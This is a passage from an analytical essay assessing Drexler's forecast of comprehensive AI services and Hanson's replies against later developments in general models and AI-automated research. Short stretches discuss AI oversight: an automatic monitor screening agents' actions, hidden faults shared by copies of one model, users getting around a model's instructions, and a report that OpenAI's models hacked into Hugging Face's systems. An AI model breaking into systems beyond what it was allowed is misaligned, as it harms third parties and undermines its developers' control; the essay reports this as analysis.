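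A collection of services needs some way to find the right one for each request. Drexler pictured tasks as points in a space, with similar tasks close together. Each service covers a region of the space like a tile, and a gap between tiles is a job that no service can do yet. He thought developers might build such a map with embeddings, the lists of numbers that neural networks use to represent images, sentences and much else. Software would turn the request into one list, q, and each service into another, k, and compare them with a standard measure called cosine similarity:

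similarity(q, k) = (q · k) / (|q| |k|).

The result is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and close to 0 when they are nearly at right angles. In an invented example with two numbers per list, a request to translate a poem is (0.9, 0.3), a translation service is (1, 0) and a face-recognition service is (0, 1). The request has a similarity of 0.95 to the translation service and 0.32 to the face recognizer, so it goes to the translator. Real embeddings have tens to thousands of numbers. The Chinese company Alibaba was already using this kind of search to recommend products from a catalogue of billions.

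When no existing service was close enough to what a request needed, the request would go to a service that builds services. This would take more time, data and computing power the first time, because the builder would have to train something new. Drexler imagined broader and slower systems behind the builder, which could search for new network designs and training methods. A collection of bounded systems could then take on a job that nobody had planned for. This depended on AI being able to do much of the development work, which Drexler forecast separately.

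Drexler wrote that complex services would be "neither atomized nor monolithic", so he did not expect a separate program for every tiny job. That forecast rules out very little. He was more definite about why developers would not put everything into one system.

### The case against one general system

Drexler expected specialized services partly because he thought combining them in a single agent would save no work. An agent that could do everything would need the equivalent of every service in the collection and a way to coordinate them. If it also improved itself, it would need the equivalent of an AI research department. Putting all this in one agent would make the parts harder for engineers to test separately, and developers would also have to give the agent a single set of goals that suited every task.

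Drexler's other reason for expecting specialized services was that he doubted one system could learn so much. Some researchers hoped to get broad abilities from end-to-end training, in which a network learns to go straight from raw input to final result without stages designed by people. Drexler pointed out that networks had trouble transferring what they learned even between similar video games. He found it implausible that the best way to get witty conversation and skilful driving would be to train one system on both. A driving system might hardly ever see a child chase a ball into the road, for instance, but a separate model of human behaviour could learn about it from playgrounds. "Generality is a challenge, not a default", he wrote, and he found it hard to imagine what it could mean for one system to generalize across all of human knowledge.

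Drexler believed that developers were already producing specialized AI services, and he recommended that they continue because it seemed safer. Engineers could test each part, and some systems could check the plans of others for faults. He thought it fortunate that his advice matched what developers were doing, since companies more readily adopt safety measures that fit their existing work.

If the description turned out wrong, companies would have to give something up to follow the advice. Drexler thought somebody would probably build a general agent unless others actively prevented it, because so many people wanted to. But he forecast that powerful services would come first and leave such an agent with little to add.

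### Why training a model for each task lost

In 2023 Matthew Barnett, who researches the economics of AI, looked back at CAIS. He still agreed with much of it but thought Drexler had missed the importance of general models. Barnett had the impression from CAIS that developers would train a new model from scratch for each task in the economy, starting with the tasks that needed the least computing power and gradually automating the harder ones. He said Drexler might not have intended this.

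Barnett's objection was that this would be extremely wasteful. It made sense while training was cheap, as it mostly was in 2018, but not if a model needed about 10^25 arithmetic operations to become good enough at its work. Suppose, to put invented numbers on his argument, that a company wants to automate 1,000 tasks. Training a separate model for each would take 1,000 × 10^25, or 10^28 operations. If the company trains one general model and then fine-tunes it for each task with 10^21 operations, it needs

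10^25 + 1,000 × 10^21 = 1.1 × 10^25

operations, which is about 900 times less.

The saving depends on the assumption that each task, taken alone, would need the full 10^25 operations. Drexler's own figures suggest that many would not. He estimated that the best systems of his time for recognizing images or speech took about 10^19 operations to train, and that a translation system took about 10^21. On a machine that did 10^15 operations per second, which then cost about $150,000, that would be about three hours and twelve days. The comparison looks very different if narrow models are that cheap:

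| Operations to train one narrow model | 1,000 narrow models | One general model and 1,000 fine-tunings | Which needs less computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | 10^28 | 1.1 × 10^25 | The general model, by a factor of about 900 |
| 10^22 | 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 | Nearly equal |
| 10^21 | 10^24 | 1.1 × 10^25 | The narrow models, by a factor of 11 |

More generally, let G be the number of operations needed for the general model, c the number for one narrow model and f the number for one fine-tuning. The general model saves computing once the number of tasks exceeds G/(c − f). With 1,000 tasks, it does so only if each narrow model needs more than about 1.1 × 10^22 operations. Barnett's argument is therefore strong for writing legal documents or fixing software, where a model needs a broad command of language and much background knowledge to be useful at all, but weak for recognizing faces.

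General models also took over translation, which needed little compute to automate separately, so training compute alone does not explain how far they spread. They spread partly because a general model can often do a new job from a written request, without fine-tuning. If f is zero and c is 10^21, the general model breaks even at 10,000 tasks. A popular chatbot may well receive more than 10,000 kinds of request, many of which no company would have thought worth a separate model. Counting operations also leaves out the time people spend deciding in advance which tasks are worth automating and gathering data for each separate model.

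Drexler saw that shared training spreads its cost, but he applied the idea mainly to copies of a system doing similar work. He explained that a thousand self-driving cars can pool their experience and share one trained system, so each car carries only a thousandth of the training cost. Developers of general models share the cost across jobs as different as translation and programming. Drexler knew that critics thought a collection of specialized systems would be expensive to develop, but he expected developers to keep costs down by reusing components. His forecast that centralized, shared training would dominate has held so far, and such training is part of the reason his forecast of separate systems failed.

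Barnett also concluded that companies could go quickly from automating almost nothing to automating almost anything. In his hypothetical example, automating any one task from scratch costs $1 trillion, but developers can instead spend $999 billion on general intelligence and then $1 billion adapting it to each task. The first task costs $1 trillion either way, but with general intelligence each later task costs only $1 billion. Barnett admitted that real models become general by degrees, which would make the change more gradual.

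He still expected some specialization, because a general model costs more to run. A company can fine-tune a large model for one job and then train a smaller one to reproduce its answers, a process called distillation. If this costs $50,000 and saves half a cent per request, the smaller model pays for itself after 10 million requests. This would suit a busy translation service much better than an AI chief executive, whose job involves few decisions but draws on almost every kind of knowledge.

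### General and specialized systems in direct contests

Specialized systems might have stayed in use despite their higher costs if they had remained clearly better. In 2020 they were still clearly better on many tests. Brown and colleagues gave GPT-3 32 worked examples for each task in SuperGLUE, a collection of language tests, and it scored 71.8, while the best fine-tuned system scored 89.0. But on the trivia test TriviaQA, GPT-3 scored 71.2% with worked examples in its prompt, while the best fine-tuned system scored 68.0% even though it could look up documents and GPT-3 could not. Most of the systems compared with GPT-3 on these tests had also started from pretrained networks.

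OpenAI published a closer comparison in *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025). Its engineers took a copy of o1, a general model that reasons at length before it answers, trained it further on hard programming problems, and designed a procedure for choosing which of its programs to submit. They entered the resulting model, o1-ioi, in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school students. Like the students, it had ten hours to solve six problems and could make 50 submissions for each. OpenAI later tested o3, the general successor to o1, on the same problems without such a procedure.

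For each part of a problem, o1-ioi wrote 10,000 programs as well as test inputs. A procedure designed by engineers then grouped the programs that gave the same outputs and ranked the groups. This earned 213 points out of 600, close to the middle of the field. Choosing 50 programs at random would have earned 156 on average. With 10,000 submissions per problem, o1-ioi could have reached 362, just over the gold medal threshold of about 360. The newer o3 wrote about 1,000 programs per problem and scored 395.64 when OpenAI submitted the 50 on which o3 had used the most computing. On some problems, o3 checked its work by writing a second, slower but simpler program and comparing the results, so it had learned a version of the testing that engineers had built into o1-ioi.

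OpenAI also simulated contests from the website Codeforces, which show how much each step contributed:

- o1 had a rating of 1673.
- Extra training on programming raised this to 1807.
- Discarding programs that failed the public tests raised it to 2092, and the full selection procedure raised it to 2214.
- o3 had a rating of 2724.

Specialization therefore raised o1's rating by 541 points, most of them from the engineers' procedure, but the next general model, o3, was rated 1,051 points above o1. On this kind of scale, a competitor rated d points higher than another should do better with probability 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)), so o3's 510-point lead over the specialized o1-ioi corresponds to a probability of about 95%.

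The contest shows that a specialized system can fall behind very quickly, which makes it a risky investment. A company that spends months tuning a model for one job may find that the next general model does the job better. The contest does not show that general training beats an equal amount of specialized training, because OpenAI gave o3 more reinforcement learning than o1, and nobody gave a specialized model the same additional training. The version of o3 that attempted the olympiad problems also had more recent data, though OpenAI checked that the problems were not in it.

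At the International Mathematical Olympiad, general models also scored higher than earlier specialized systems. In 2024 Google DeepMind tested two specialized systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, on the competition's problems. People first translated the problems into a formal language that a computer can check, and the systems spent up to three days on some of them. They solved four of the six problems and scored 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal. In 2025 a version of Google's general model Gemini worked from the ordinary English text within the students' time limit. It solved five problems and scored 35 points, enough for gold. OpenAI reported the same score for an experimental general model.

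The problems change every year, so part of the difference could be luck. Google had also given Gemini a set of good solutions to other problems and some general advice about olympiads. The company Harmonic reported that Aristotle, its specialized theorem-proving system, had also solved five of the 2025 problems, with computer-checked proofs. By then general models had matched specialized systems, but not clearly surpassed them, in a field that Drexler had named as likely to have its own systems.

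Chess, by contrast, suits a specialized program for the same reasons Go does. In August 2025, Google's Kaggle website held a chess tournament for general language models, which o3 won by beating xAI's Grok 4 in all four games of the final. Several models made elementary blunders, and some lost games because they kept proposing illegal moves. Stockfish, a free chess program that runs on a phone, would have beaten any of them easily because it has the rules built in and examines millions of positions per second. A general model can also run Stockfish when somebody asks for a good move, which is how Drexler thought broad systems would work.

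Drexler was wrong to forecast that services as different as translation and theorem proving would run on distinct systems. The same general models now do both and also help find security flaws in software, another service he listed. Specialized systems remain ahead in some areas where he expected them, including board games and driving. His weaker claim, that developers "readily could" build the services separately, may be true even of translation, but few developers now have a reason to try.

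### Drexler's view in 2023

Drexler assessed his own report in 2023, shortly after OpenAI released GPT-4. He wrote that language models had "diverged far from anything I'd anticipated", but that his abstract model of AI development still fitted reality quite well. He acknowledged that he had imagined specialized systems providing specialized services, whereas language models were one general technology that could translate, summarize, answer medical questions and write programs.

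He also gave up part of his argument about complexity. Language models had shown how one system could contain a broad range of abilities, which he said undercut the argument "significantly (but not decisively)". His assessment seems about right, although his complaint that engineers can't separate and test the parts applies to general models even more than he expected.

Drexler's main reply was that general models make specialization easier. Developers can adapt one model to medicine or law by prompting, fine-tuning or distilling it, and the result is often cheaper or more reliable. A model with broad knowledge can still have a narrow role, just as an educated person can work as a translator. This was consistent with his report, which included a chapter on how a translation system could know a lot about the world and still only translate.

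The reply keeps the idea of services but changes what specialization means. In 2019, a specialized service was mostly a separate system with its own training, and its limits came partly from what it had never learned. A general model with a legal prompt has learned about far more than law, and its limits come from its instructions and the tools its developer lets it use. A user who gets around the instructions may be able to use the model's other abilities, and fine-tuning does not reliably remove them. Drexler had counted on controlling what a system knows as one of several ways to keep it safe, but developers give up much of that control when they start from a general model.

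Drexler predicted in 2023 that the leading products would use several models even for language tasks, and that the part people talk to would coordinate the rest. This forecast has partly held. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in 2025, ChatGPT used a router to send easy questions to a fast model and hard ones to a slower model. General models also hand work to search engines and calculators. But both models behind OpenAI's router were general, and they differed mostly in how long they reasoned.

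The idea of experts inside a network has proved more accurate. DeepSeek-V3, a model the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses only about 37 billion for each token, because one component selects a few experts each time. Drexler was right that dividing the work would become more attractive as models grew. However, the experts train together as one network and do not divide the work as a company's departments do. They also make a general model cheaper to run, which weakens the economic case for separate services.

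### Whether copies of one model count as many AIs

Barnett thought Drexler deserved credit for predicting "millions of AIs" rather than one huge system that acts as a unified entity. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who then worked at OpenAI, disagreed. He argued that millions of copies of GPT-4 might be running at any moment, but they all had the same weights. He pointed out that Yudkowsky had also expected an advanced AI to copy itself, so the number of copies did not favor either view.

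Kokotajlo thought the useful question was how much the AIs differed. Copies of GPT-4 had the same memories and, apart from the influence of their prompts, the same values, and they all changed together when OpenAI updated the model. He saw no separate modules that companies could buy from different suppliers and combine, and no reason to expect copies of a much more powerful later version to split into rival factions. He wrote that the field could have developed as Drexler described, but it had produced "three big labs with three big foundation models".

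Barnett agreed that GPT-4 was very general and not modular, and that this counted against Drexler. But he thought Kokotajlo was answering a different question. Barnett considered an entity unified if it acted as one, as a brain does despite having billions of neurons. Copies of GPT-4 did not plan together or pursue any long-term goal. Each performed a bounded service for whoever had written the prompt, as Drexler had said AI would. Barnett added that a general model could still do specialized work, just as people have general abilities but divide their labour into thousands of occupations.

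If a bank and a burglar use copies of the same model, the copies will work against each other. Two separately trained models can also work together if the same company gives them the same instructions. Sharing weights is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for models to act as one. Kokotajlo's point is stronger for behavior that the prompt doesn't determine. If training has left a model with a hidden fault or an unwanted aim, every copy has it, and a second copy is less likely to detect it than a separately trained model would be. Drexler wanted diverse systems mainly so that they could check one another, and for that purpose many copies of one model are more like a single AI than like many different ones.

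Drexler's forecast of many AIs has held so far if it means many bounded services running at once, but it has failed if it means many independently trained minds. Kokotajlo said he would change his opinion if there were millions of different fine-tuned versions of the largest models, owned by different companies. He saw something like this only among smaller models, such as the variants people had made from Meta's open model Llama.

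Other readers argued about who would own the services. Barnett expected a few firms to supply nearly all the general models, because a developer that trained with a hundredth of the leader's computing power would have almost no customers. He also noted that a fault in one of those models could spread to most of the AI in the economy, although so few suppliers might be easier to regulate. One reader replied that CAIS had never been a forecast about the number of companies, and remembered Drexler saying he could easily imagine the whole collection of services on one floor of DeepMind's building.

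This defence is fair. Drexler compared the collection of services to a market and valued competition between systems, but one company can run competing systems. His forecast was about how developers would build AI, not who would employ them. Barnett accepted that CAIS was compatible with a concentrated industry. The dominance of a few companies therefore counts more against Hanson's picture of many AI projects than against Drexler's forecast.

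### A patchwork of general agents

In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) returned to Drexler's idea after general models had become normal. Citing CAIS as a precedent, they argued that AGI might first appear as a "patchwork", a network of agents that can together do all the tasks people routinely do, although no single agent can do them all.

In one example, four agents produce a financial report. The first takes the request and divides up the work, the second searches for news and company filings, the third extracts the revenue and profit figures, and the fourth writes and runs programs to look for trends. The first agent then combines the results. None of the four could produce the report alone, because each lacks a tool or skill that another has.

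The economic argument is close to Drexler's. Tomašev and colleagues think the most capable models are far too expensive for most tasks, so businesses will choose cheaper ones that are good enough, and progress will depend on software that sends each job to the right agent. They stress common protocols, such as Anthropic's Model Context Protocol, which connects models to outside tools and data. If connecting agents stays difficult, the network will stay sparse, but if it becomes very easy, the network could grow quickly, and a better coordinating program could make it much more capable almost at once.

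The patchwork view does not depend on Drexler's failed forecast that services would differ largely because of how developers built and trained them. Agents in a patchwork can be copies of one general model with different tools and instructions. Tomašev and colleagues count this as an advantage, because copies should find it easier to cooperate. The four agents in the financial example could all run on the same weights. In that case, the model might be able to write the whole report itself if given all the tools, and dividing the work would save money or time without adding any new ability.

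The low price of specialized models also supports the forecast less than it seems to. Tomašev and colleagues expect that specialized models may still be slightly cheaper even if the best general models fall sharply in price. But a slight saving may not cover the cost of making and maintaining a specialized model. If the saving in the earlier distillation example fell from half a cent to a twentieth of a cent per request, the company would need 100 million requests to recover its $50,000, so only its busiest services would be worth specializing.

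Single agents have meanwhile improved faster than Tomašev and colleagues allowed for in their patchwork argument. They supported their claim that agents have patchy skills partly by noting that most models could manage only software tasks that take a person less than three hours. Five months later, METR added an estimate for Claude Mythos Preview that was more than five times as long. Each such gain reduces the number of jobs that need a group of agents, but it also improves the agents in each group. The forecast that the first AGI will be a patchwork of many models rather than a single one is therefore unresolved.

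Drexler and the DeepMind group disagree most about safety. Drexler thought a collection of services would be easier to understand and control than one powerful agent. Tomašev and colleagues worry that a patchwork could become generally intelligent without anyone noticing, because developers usually test models one at a time. They suggest watching for networks that routinely solve problems none of their members can solve alone, over a wide enough range of subjects. The members may include people. If the agents set the goals and hire people only for narrow jobs, such as manual work, Tomašev and colleagues would still call the network a patchwork AGI, in a weaker sense.

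## Drexler's forecast that AI research would be automated task by task

Drexler's collection of services could become comprehensive only if developers kept adding new ones. He expected AI to do more and more of that work too, since AI research consists of tasks that machines could take over one after another. Each automated task would help developers build better systems, which could then automate more tasks.

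Drexler called the task-by-task automation of AI research the most direct path to an "intelligence explosion". The mathematician I. J. Good had argued in the 1960s that a machine more intelligent than any person could design still better machines, which would leave human intelligence far behind. Later writers usually imagined a single agent improving itself. Drexler thought the explosion could come from the research process as a whole, without anyone building such an agent.

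### How the loop would work

AI research includes designing training methods, building benchmarks, searching for better network designs and developing chips. Drexler pointed out that none of these jobs requires every skill. By 2019 developers already had programs that searched for network designs, chose the settings for training runs and helped to prepare training data. He expected a loop to grow out of such tools:

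1. Developers use AI for part of their research, such as finding a better network design.
2. They use the result in their next system.
3. The new system does the same research tasks better, or takes on new ones.
4. People do less of the work in each round, and the rounds get shorter.

In this loop, an AI system helps with the research that produces its successor but does not rewrite itself. Developers can test the successor before they use it. In a local takeoff, by contrast, an agent changes its own program, becomes better at programming, and uses its new skill to make the next change.

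Drexler saw little reason to build a self-improving agent. It would be hard to test in parts, and it might have only its own experience to learn from, whereas developers can pool the experience of many copies of an ordinary system. He also argued that an agent would have to be good at developing AI before it could improve itself much, and that its owners could immediately use that skill in their ordinary research.

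Drexler concluded that "AGI agents offer no compelling value". He was responding to two common beliefs, that self-improving AI would almost unavoidably produce general agents and that such agents would be too useful for anyone to resist building. He thought the first was wrong because AI research could be automated task by task, without a general agent. He argued against the second that customers and governments want results, such as a proof or a spacecraft design, and that services could supply these on request.

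In Drexler's forecast, people could still take part at any stage of AI research, but over time they would do less of the technical work and spend more time describing tasks and judging results.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI report

Most measurements of AI doing AI research come from the companies that develop the AI. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, describes how the company uses its general model, Claude. In September Anthropic added an index of how much research Claude leads, which Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes. All the figures in this table are Anthropic's own:

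| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Share of newly merged code that Claude wrote | Low single digits (before February 2025) | Over 80% (May 2026) |
| Code merged per engineer per day, compared with 2024 | 1 | 8 times as much (second quarter of 2026) |
| Claude's success rate on the most open-ended programming tasks | About 26% (late 2025) | 76% (May 2026) |
| Average speed-up of a small training program | About 3 times (May 2025) | About 52 times (April 2026) |
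| Share of AI research and development that Claude leads | Under 1% (February 2026) | 26% (August 2026) |

The code figure counts lines that engineers merged into Anthropic's production software. It is probably a little low, because Anthropic can't trace every line and some of the rest came from other programs. But lines of code measure quantity, and Anthropic says the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. The success rates depend on the judgement of another copy of Claude. For the speed-up test, Anthropic asks each new model to make a program run faster while still passing correctness checks. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. The program leaves a lot of room for improvement, so Anthropic warns against expecting a 52-fold speed-up in real training.

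The September index uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI has no part in the work, to AL5, where it works with no person involved. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. By August, more than 90% of the work was at AL3 or higher, and none was at AL5. Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models* gives the starting point as 1% in March, which hardly changes the trend. Anthropic based the index on Slack messages and other work records and used its own models to rate the work. Nobody outside the company has checked the index.

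Anthropic has also tested whether Claude can direct research. In one project, Claude agents studied how well a weaker model can supervise the training of a stronger one. The score was the share of a gap that they closed:

(result − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

The gap ran from the weak supervisor's performance to the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of it in a week. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of computing. The agents designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and the scoring method, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-size models.

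In another test, Anthropic took 129 moments when a researcher had taken an unhelpful direction and asked Claude models what they would have done next. A second copy of Claude, which could see how each session ended, preferred Claude Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64% of the time. In 127 other moments when the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. Claude can therefore often improve on a researcher's mistakes, but it would also often have replaced a good decision with a worse one.

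OpenAI made a similar claim about its own systems in *Research acceleration* (September 2026). By its own measurements, it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks that take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct the system and set research priorities.

### Two research papers by AI agents

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) independently tested agents on a harder job, answering the main questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question was about the personas that language models adopt. The other asked for a way to detect when the data given to a model that works with tables has shifted. The answers weren't online, so the agents could not look them up. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of access to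 the model and additional money for computing to answer each question. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agents' papers as conference reviewers would.

Both papers clearly failed, scoring 2 and 1 out of 6. Reviewers found the experiments poorly chosen and the writing hard to follow. One agent tried a few methods of detecting shifted data that failed, then concluded that no such method would work. Its reviewer called that conclusion "a huge leap".

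The agents started with sensible ideas, similar to the researchers' own early ideas, but gave up on them after small, weak experiments. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five hours. Other AI systems reviewed the work and pointed out many of the same faults the researchers later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Both agents finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

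The agents did much better at the engineering. They surveyed earlier research, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Kirgis and colleagues had to fix a bug in the agents' scaffold, extend the deadline and ask for clearer writing, but they did not help with the engineering. Before the test, nine of the 11 collaborators who answered the question expected the agents to get stuck in a series of errors they couldn't fix.

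This fits Anthropic's results better than it might seem. In the project on weak supervisors, the agents could measure their progress against a fixed score, and in the speed test they could time the program, but the agents writing papers had to decide what would count as a convincing answer. AI can already do much of the research whose goal a person has defined, but it is far less reliable when it also has to choose the goal.

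Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written them. The researchers also disclosed that some of them were already known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. To check whether the mistakes came from the model or its scaffold, they repeated one test with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own scaffold. GPT-5.6 Sol found better data but made most of the same mistakes, and it used its whole budget in about two days. The researchers could not test Anthropic's strongest model because Anthropic had limited its abilities in AI research.

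### Whether the loop sustains itself

AI can do a large share of AI research without making progress much faster. In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic said its research was significantly faster with AI's help but that it did not yet believe the pace had doubled, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs of R&D Acceleration* (2026). In a March survey of 130 Anthropic staff, however, the median respondent claimed to produce about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as without AI. Anthropic thought the true gain was somewhat lower, partly because METR had found that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them.

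Amdahl's law helps explain how so much extra code can produce such a modest gain. Suppose, hypothetically, that writing code takes half the time of a research project and AI makes it eight times as fast. The whole project then goes only about 1.8 times as fast (1 / (0.5 + 0.5/8)). Anthropic has found that human code review has become a bottleneck, and experiments still need computers no matter how quickly someone writes the code.

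A faster pace is also different from a loop that keeps accelerating by itself. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, set out the condition for such a loop. Their model includes algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when developers need half as much computing to train an equally capable model. Holding the number of researchers and the supply of computing constant, the model asks how the rate of new improvements responds to efficiency. The response is

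E = a + b × c.

Each letter is an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. Here a is the direct effect of past improvements on the rate of new ones, which can be small because easy ideas run out. The other two describe Drexler's loop, with c as the effect of efficiency on AI's capabilities and b as the effect of those capabilities on the rate of new improvements.

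Acceleration sustains itself if E is greater than 1. Suppose efficiency doubles. If E is 0.5, developers add improvements 1.4 times as fast, but the stock they add to is twice as large, so the growth rate falls by about 29%. If E is 1.5, they add improvements 2.8 times as fast, and the growth rate rises by about 41%. Good was therefore wrong to call an explosion unquestionable. Even if machines did all the research, growth could slow if the difficulty of finding new ideas rose quickly enough.

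Cunningham and colleagues measured AI capabilities in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. They calculated that each extra point would have to raise research productivity by at least 15% for acceleration to sustain itself. They roughly estimated that each point had raised it by 9% since coding agents arrived. Over ten points, gains of 9% would multiply productivity by 2.4, compared with 4 for gains of 15%.

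The estimate of 9% depends on engineers' reported gains, so it may be too high for the same reason as Anthropic's survey. Estimates of how fast algorithms improve also range from about 3 to 10 times a year, and no company has published how much computing its AI researchers use. But the paper reports ample evidence that the effect has been growing, and it does not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. Anthropic's index, published two days after the paper, supports the idea that AI's part in research is growing, but it measures how people and AI divide the work, so it can't show whether the loop has reached the threshold.

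Other assessments from 2026 are similarly cautious. Todd, for example, judged in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to speed up progress by much.

Automating one task at a time could also speed up progress only temporarily. Suppose training a model requires two processes that each cost $1 million, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI made that process free, training would still cost $1 million, so efficiency would double and then stop improving. Cunningham and colleagues think AI may help most where results are easy to check, such as making software run faster, and least with new designs for models. Rising revenue could prolong progress by letting companies buy more computers. Drexler's suggestion that the loop could produce an intelligence explosion is unresolved.

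### Gradual automation without a self-modifying system

The forecast that automation would come gradually has held so far. Claude first wrote snippets of code, then whole files, then ran experiments and passed work to other agents. People moved from writing code to directing and reviewing it, much as Drexler expected. But the change was less orderly than task-by-task replacement. Claude took part in nearly all of Anthropic's research by August, and automation advanced largely because Claude needed less help with the same work. In earlier Anthropic figures, the average number of human interventions per programming session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025.

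Gradual automation can still be fast. Drexler gave no timetable, but he wrote that the automation of AI research was already accelerating, and he saw no obvious limit to how fast it could make AI develop. An increase from under 1% to 26% in six months therefore fits his forecast. It would be harder to reconcile with the view of some experts at a July 2025 workshop, described in CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, that AI's use in research was a mundane extension of existing software tools.

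Drexler's claim that the loop needs no self-modifying system has also held so far. A released model's weights stay the same while it works, and researchers use the model to help build a different one. Someone who agreed with Yudkowsky might reply that a series of models, each building the next, is still self-improvement. This reply has some force, since Anthropic uses "recursive self-improvement" for an AI that designs and develops its successor without people. Anthropic also warns that rare faults in today's models could compound from one generation to the next. Separate generations give developers a chance to find such faults, but only if they can test each new model well enough.

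Drexler was too confident that control would be easy. He thought basic research needed little human intervention because its results do not have to affect the outside world directly. But agents can affect the world while developers are still testing them, and keeping control of them can slow development. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that OpenAI paused some training after finding that its models had hacked into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI company.

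### General agents as research workers

Drexler's forecast that specialized tools would automate AI research has failed. He had in mind programs like those that searched for network designs, but Claude, a general language model, now writes the code, runs the experiments, reviews other people's changes and suggests what to try next. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve is closer to what he pictured, because it searches for better algorithms through a structured process, but it uses a general language model to propose the candidates that a separate program tests.

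A defender of Drexler could reply that no single agent runs all the research. Anthropic had about 30,000 agents at work on its main internal platform at any one time in August, each with a limited job, and people decided what the company should pursue. On this view, the company is the intelligent system and the agents are services within it. Drexler wrote that loosely connected activities would be enough to advance AI, and that still describes how the research is done.

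The reply supports Drexler's account of how the work is organized, but not his forecast that specialized systems would do it. Anthropic's agents use general models that can move from one research task to another. The reply also depends on people continuing to organize the work, and they already leave much of the supervision to machines. An automatic monitor checks every action by Anthropic's agents, and in August it blocked more than 21,000 of them, or about one in 47,000. Another system flags about 100,000 records of agents' work each week, and people look at about 50 of them. Most of the reply would fail if Claude also learned to choose good research questions, which the two rejected papers suggest it can't yet do reliably.

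By 2023 Drexler thought that language models had made general agents more accessible than he had expected, and that developers would probably build them even though AI services had reduced their value. He still knew of no persuasive argument that a powerful unified agent would be better than a group of agents with limited tasks.

Drexler's claim that general agents offer no compelling value was wrong if it covers the agents companies use today. Developers could have built a separate tool for each research task, but they chose general agents because one agent can write a program, find out why it fails and change the experiment. Drexler mostly meant a more ambitious kind of agent, one that improves itself and pursues its own goals in the world. His claim about that kind is unresolved because nobody has built such an agent or the comprehensive services that he thought would make it unnecessary.

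## Hanson's forecast of slow automation and his bet on language-model revenue

Hanson replied to Drexler's report a month after it came out, in *How lumpy AI services?* (February 2019). He compared AI services to business firms and sided with Drexler against critics who expected one large system. He expected AI to spread as earlier automation had, through many useful but modest products whose effects would add up slowly. In line with this view, he bet in 2020 that GPT-3 and its relatives would earn little money, and he lost.

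### Why Hanson expected many modest products

Hanson calls innovation "lumpy" when most progress comes from a few big advances. He had long argued that it seldom is, which makes a local takeoff unlikely. He noticed that Drexler's report was about a different property, the lumpiness of tasks. A service is a large lump if splitting its work among several systems would be much less efficient. Because the two properties are independent, AI could advance in many small steps and still end up as one system that does everything. Hanson's older argument therefore did not show that developers would build separate services.

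To fill this gap, Hanson turned to what economists know about the size of firms. Most scholars now think Marx and Engels were wrong to expect that a single monopolist would dominate each industry and that the monopolists would merge, because being large helps a firm only in certain conditions. A firm does better to make something itself if the work needs close coordination with its main decisions, or if a contract with a supplier would be hard to write. Otherwise it usually does better to buy. Hanson thought people who pictured one enormous AI were repeating Marx's mistake and also underestimating, as beginners do, how hard it is to build large software without dividing it into parts.

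*How Lumpy AI Services?* quotes several critics of Drexler who thought the efficient lump might be very large. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, expected services to come first because they need less computing power. But he expected a single agent to do most tasks better once somebody could build one, because training one network end to end had beaten more structured methods in vision and language. Another critic wrote that if many services needed similar faculties, it would probably be more efficient to combine them. Hanson answered that even the best learning systems of 2019 had a lot of internal structure, and that systems with a much wider scope would need even more.

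The critics more accurately forecast how developers would train models, because using one trained model for many jobs proved cheaper than training a separate model for each. Hanson's comparison with firms could have led him to the same conclusion, since spreading a large cost over many products is a standard reason for firms to be large. His forecast of many modest products has partly held. Companies sell many kinds of limited AI products, but many of these run on general models from a few developers.

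### Two decades of American job data

Hanson also looked for signs that automation was speeding up. The University of Virginia's announcement of one of his talks, *Where Does Automation Win, in the Short Run and Very Long Run?*, lists three questions that researchers can answer with job data: what predicts how automated a job is, how those predictors have changed over two decades, and what happens to a job's pay and employment as it becomes more automated.

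In *Testing the Automation Revolution Hypothesis* (2020), Keller Scholl and Hanson tested which of 251 job features from O*NET, a government database, best predicted expert reports of how automated jobs were. The 1,505 reports covered 832 types of American job between 1999 and 2019. The best 25 features together explained about 55% of the variation in automation. Pay, employment and two published measures of vulnerability to automation explained only about 15%.

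Scholl and Hanson found that the job features that best predicted automation fitted traditional automation and did not change over the 20 years. A new kind of automation should have made different features matter. Automation did increase, but apparently because the jobs had become more suitable for it. Jobs that became more automated did not tend to lose pay or workers.

The study is good evidence that no automation revolution had begun by 2019, but much weaker evidence about what would follow, because its data end before GPT-3. According to *Robin Hanson on the futurist focus on AI* (Bergal, 2019), Hanson still expected human-level AI to take at least a century, while AI researchers typically said about 50 years.

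### The bet of August 2020

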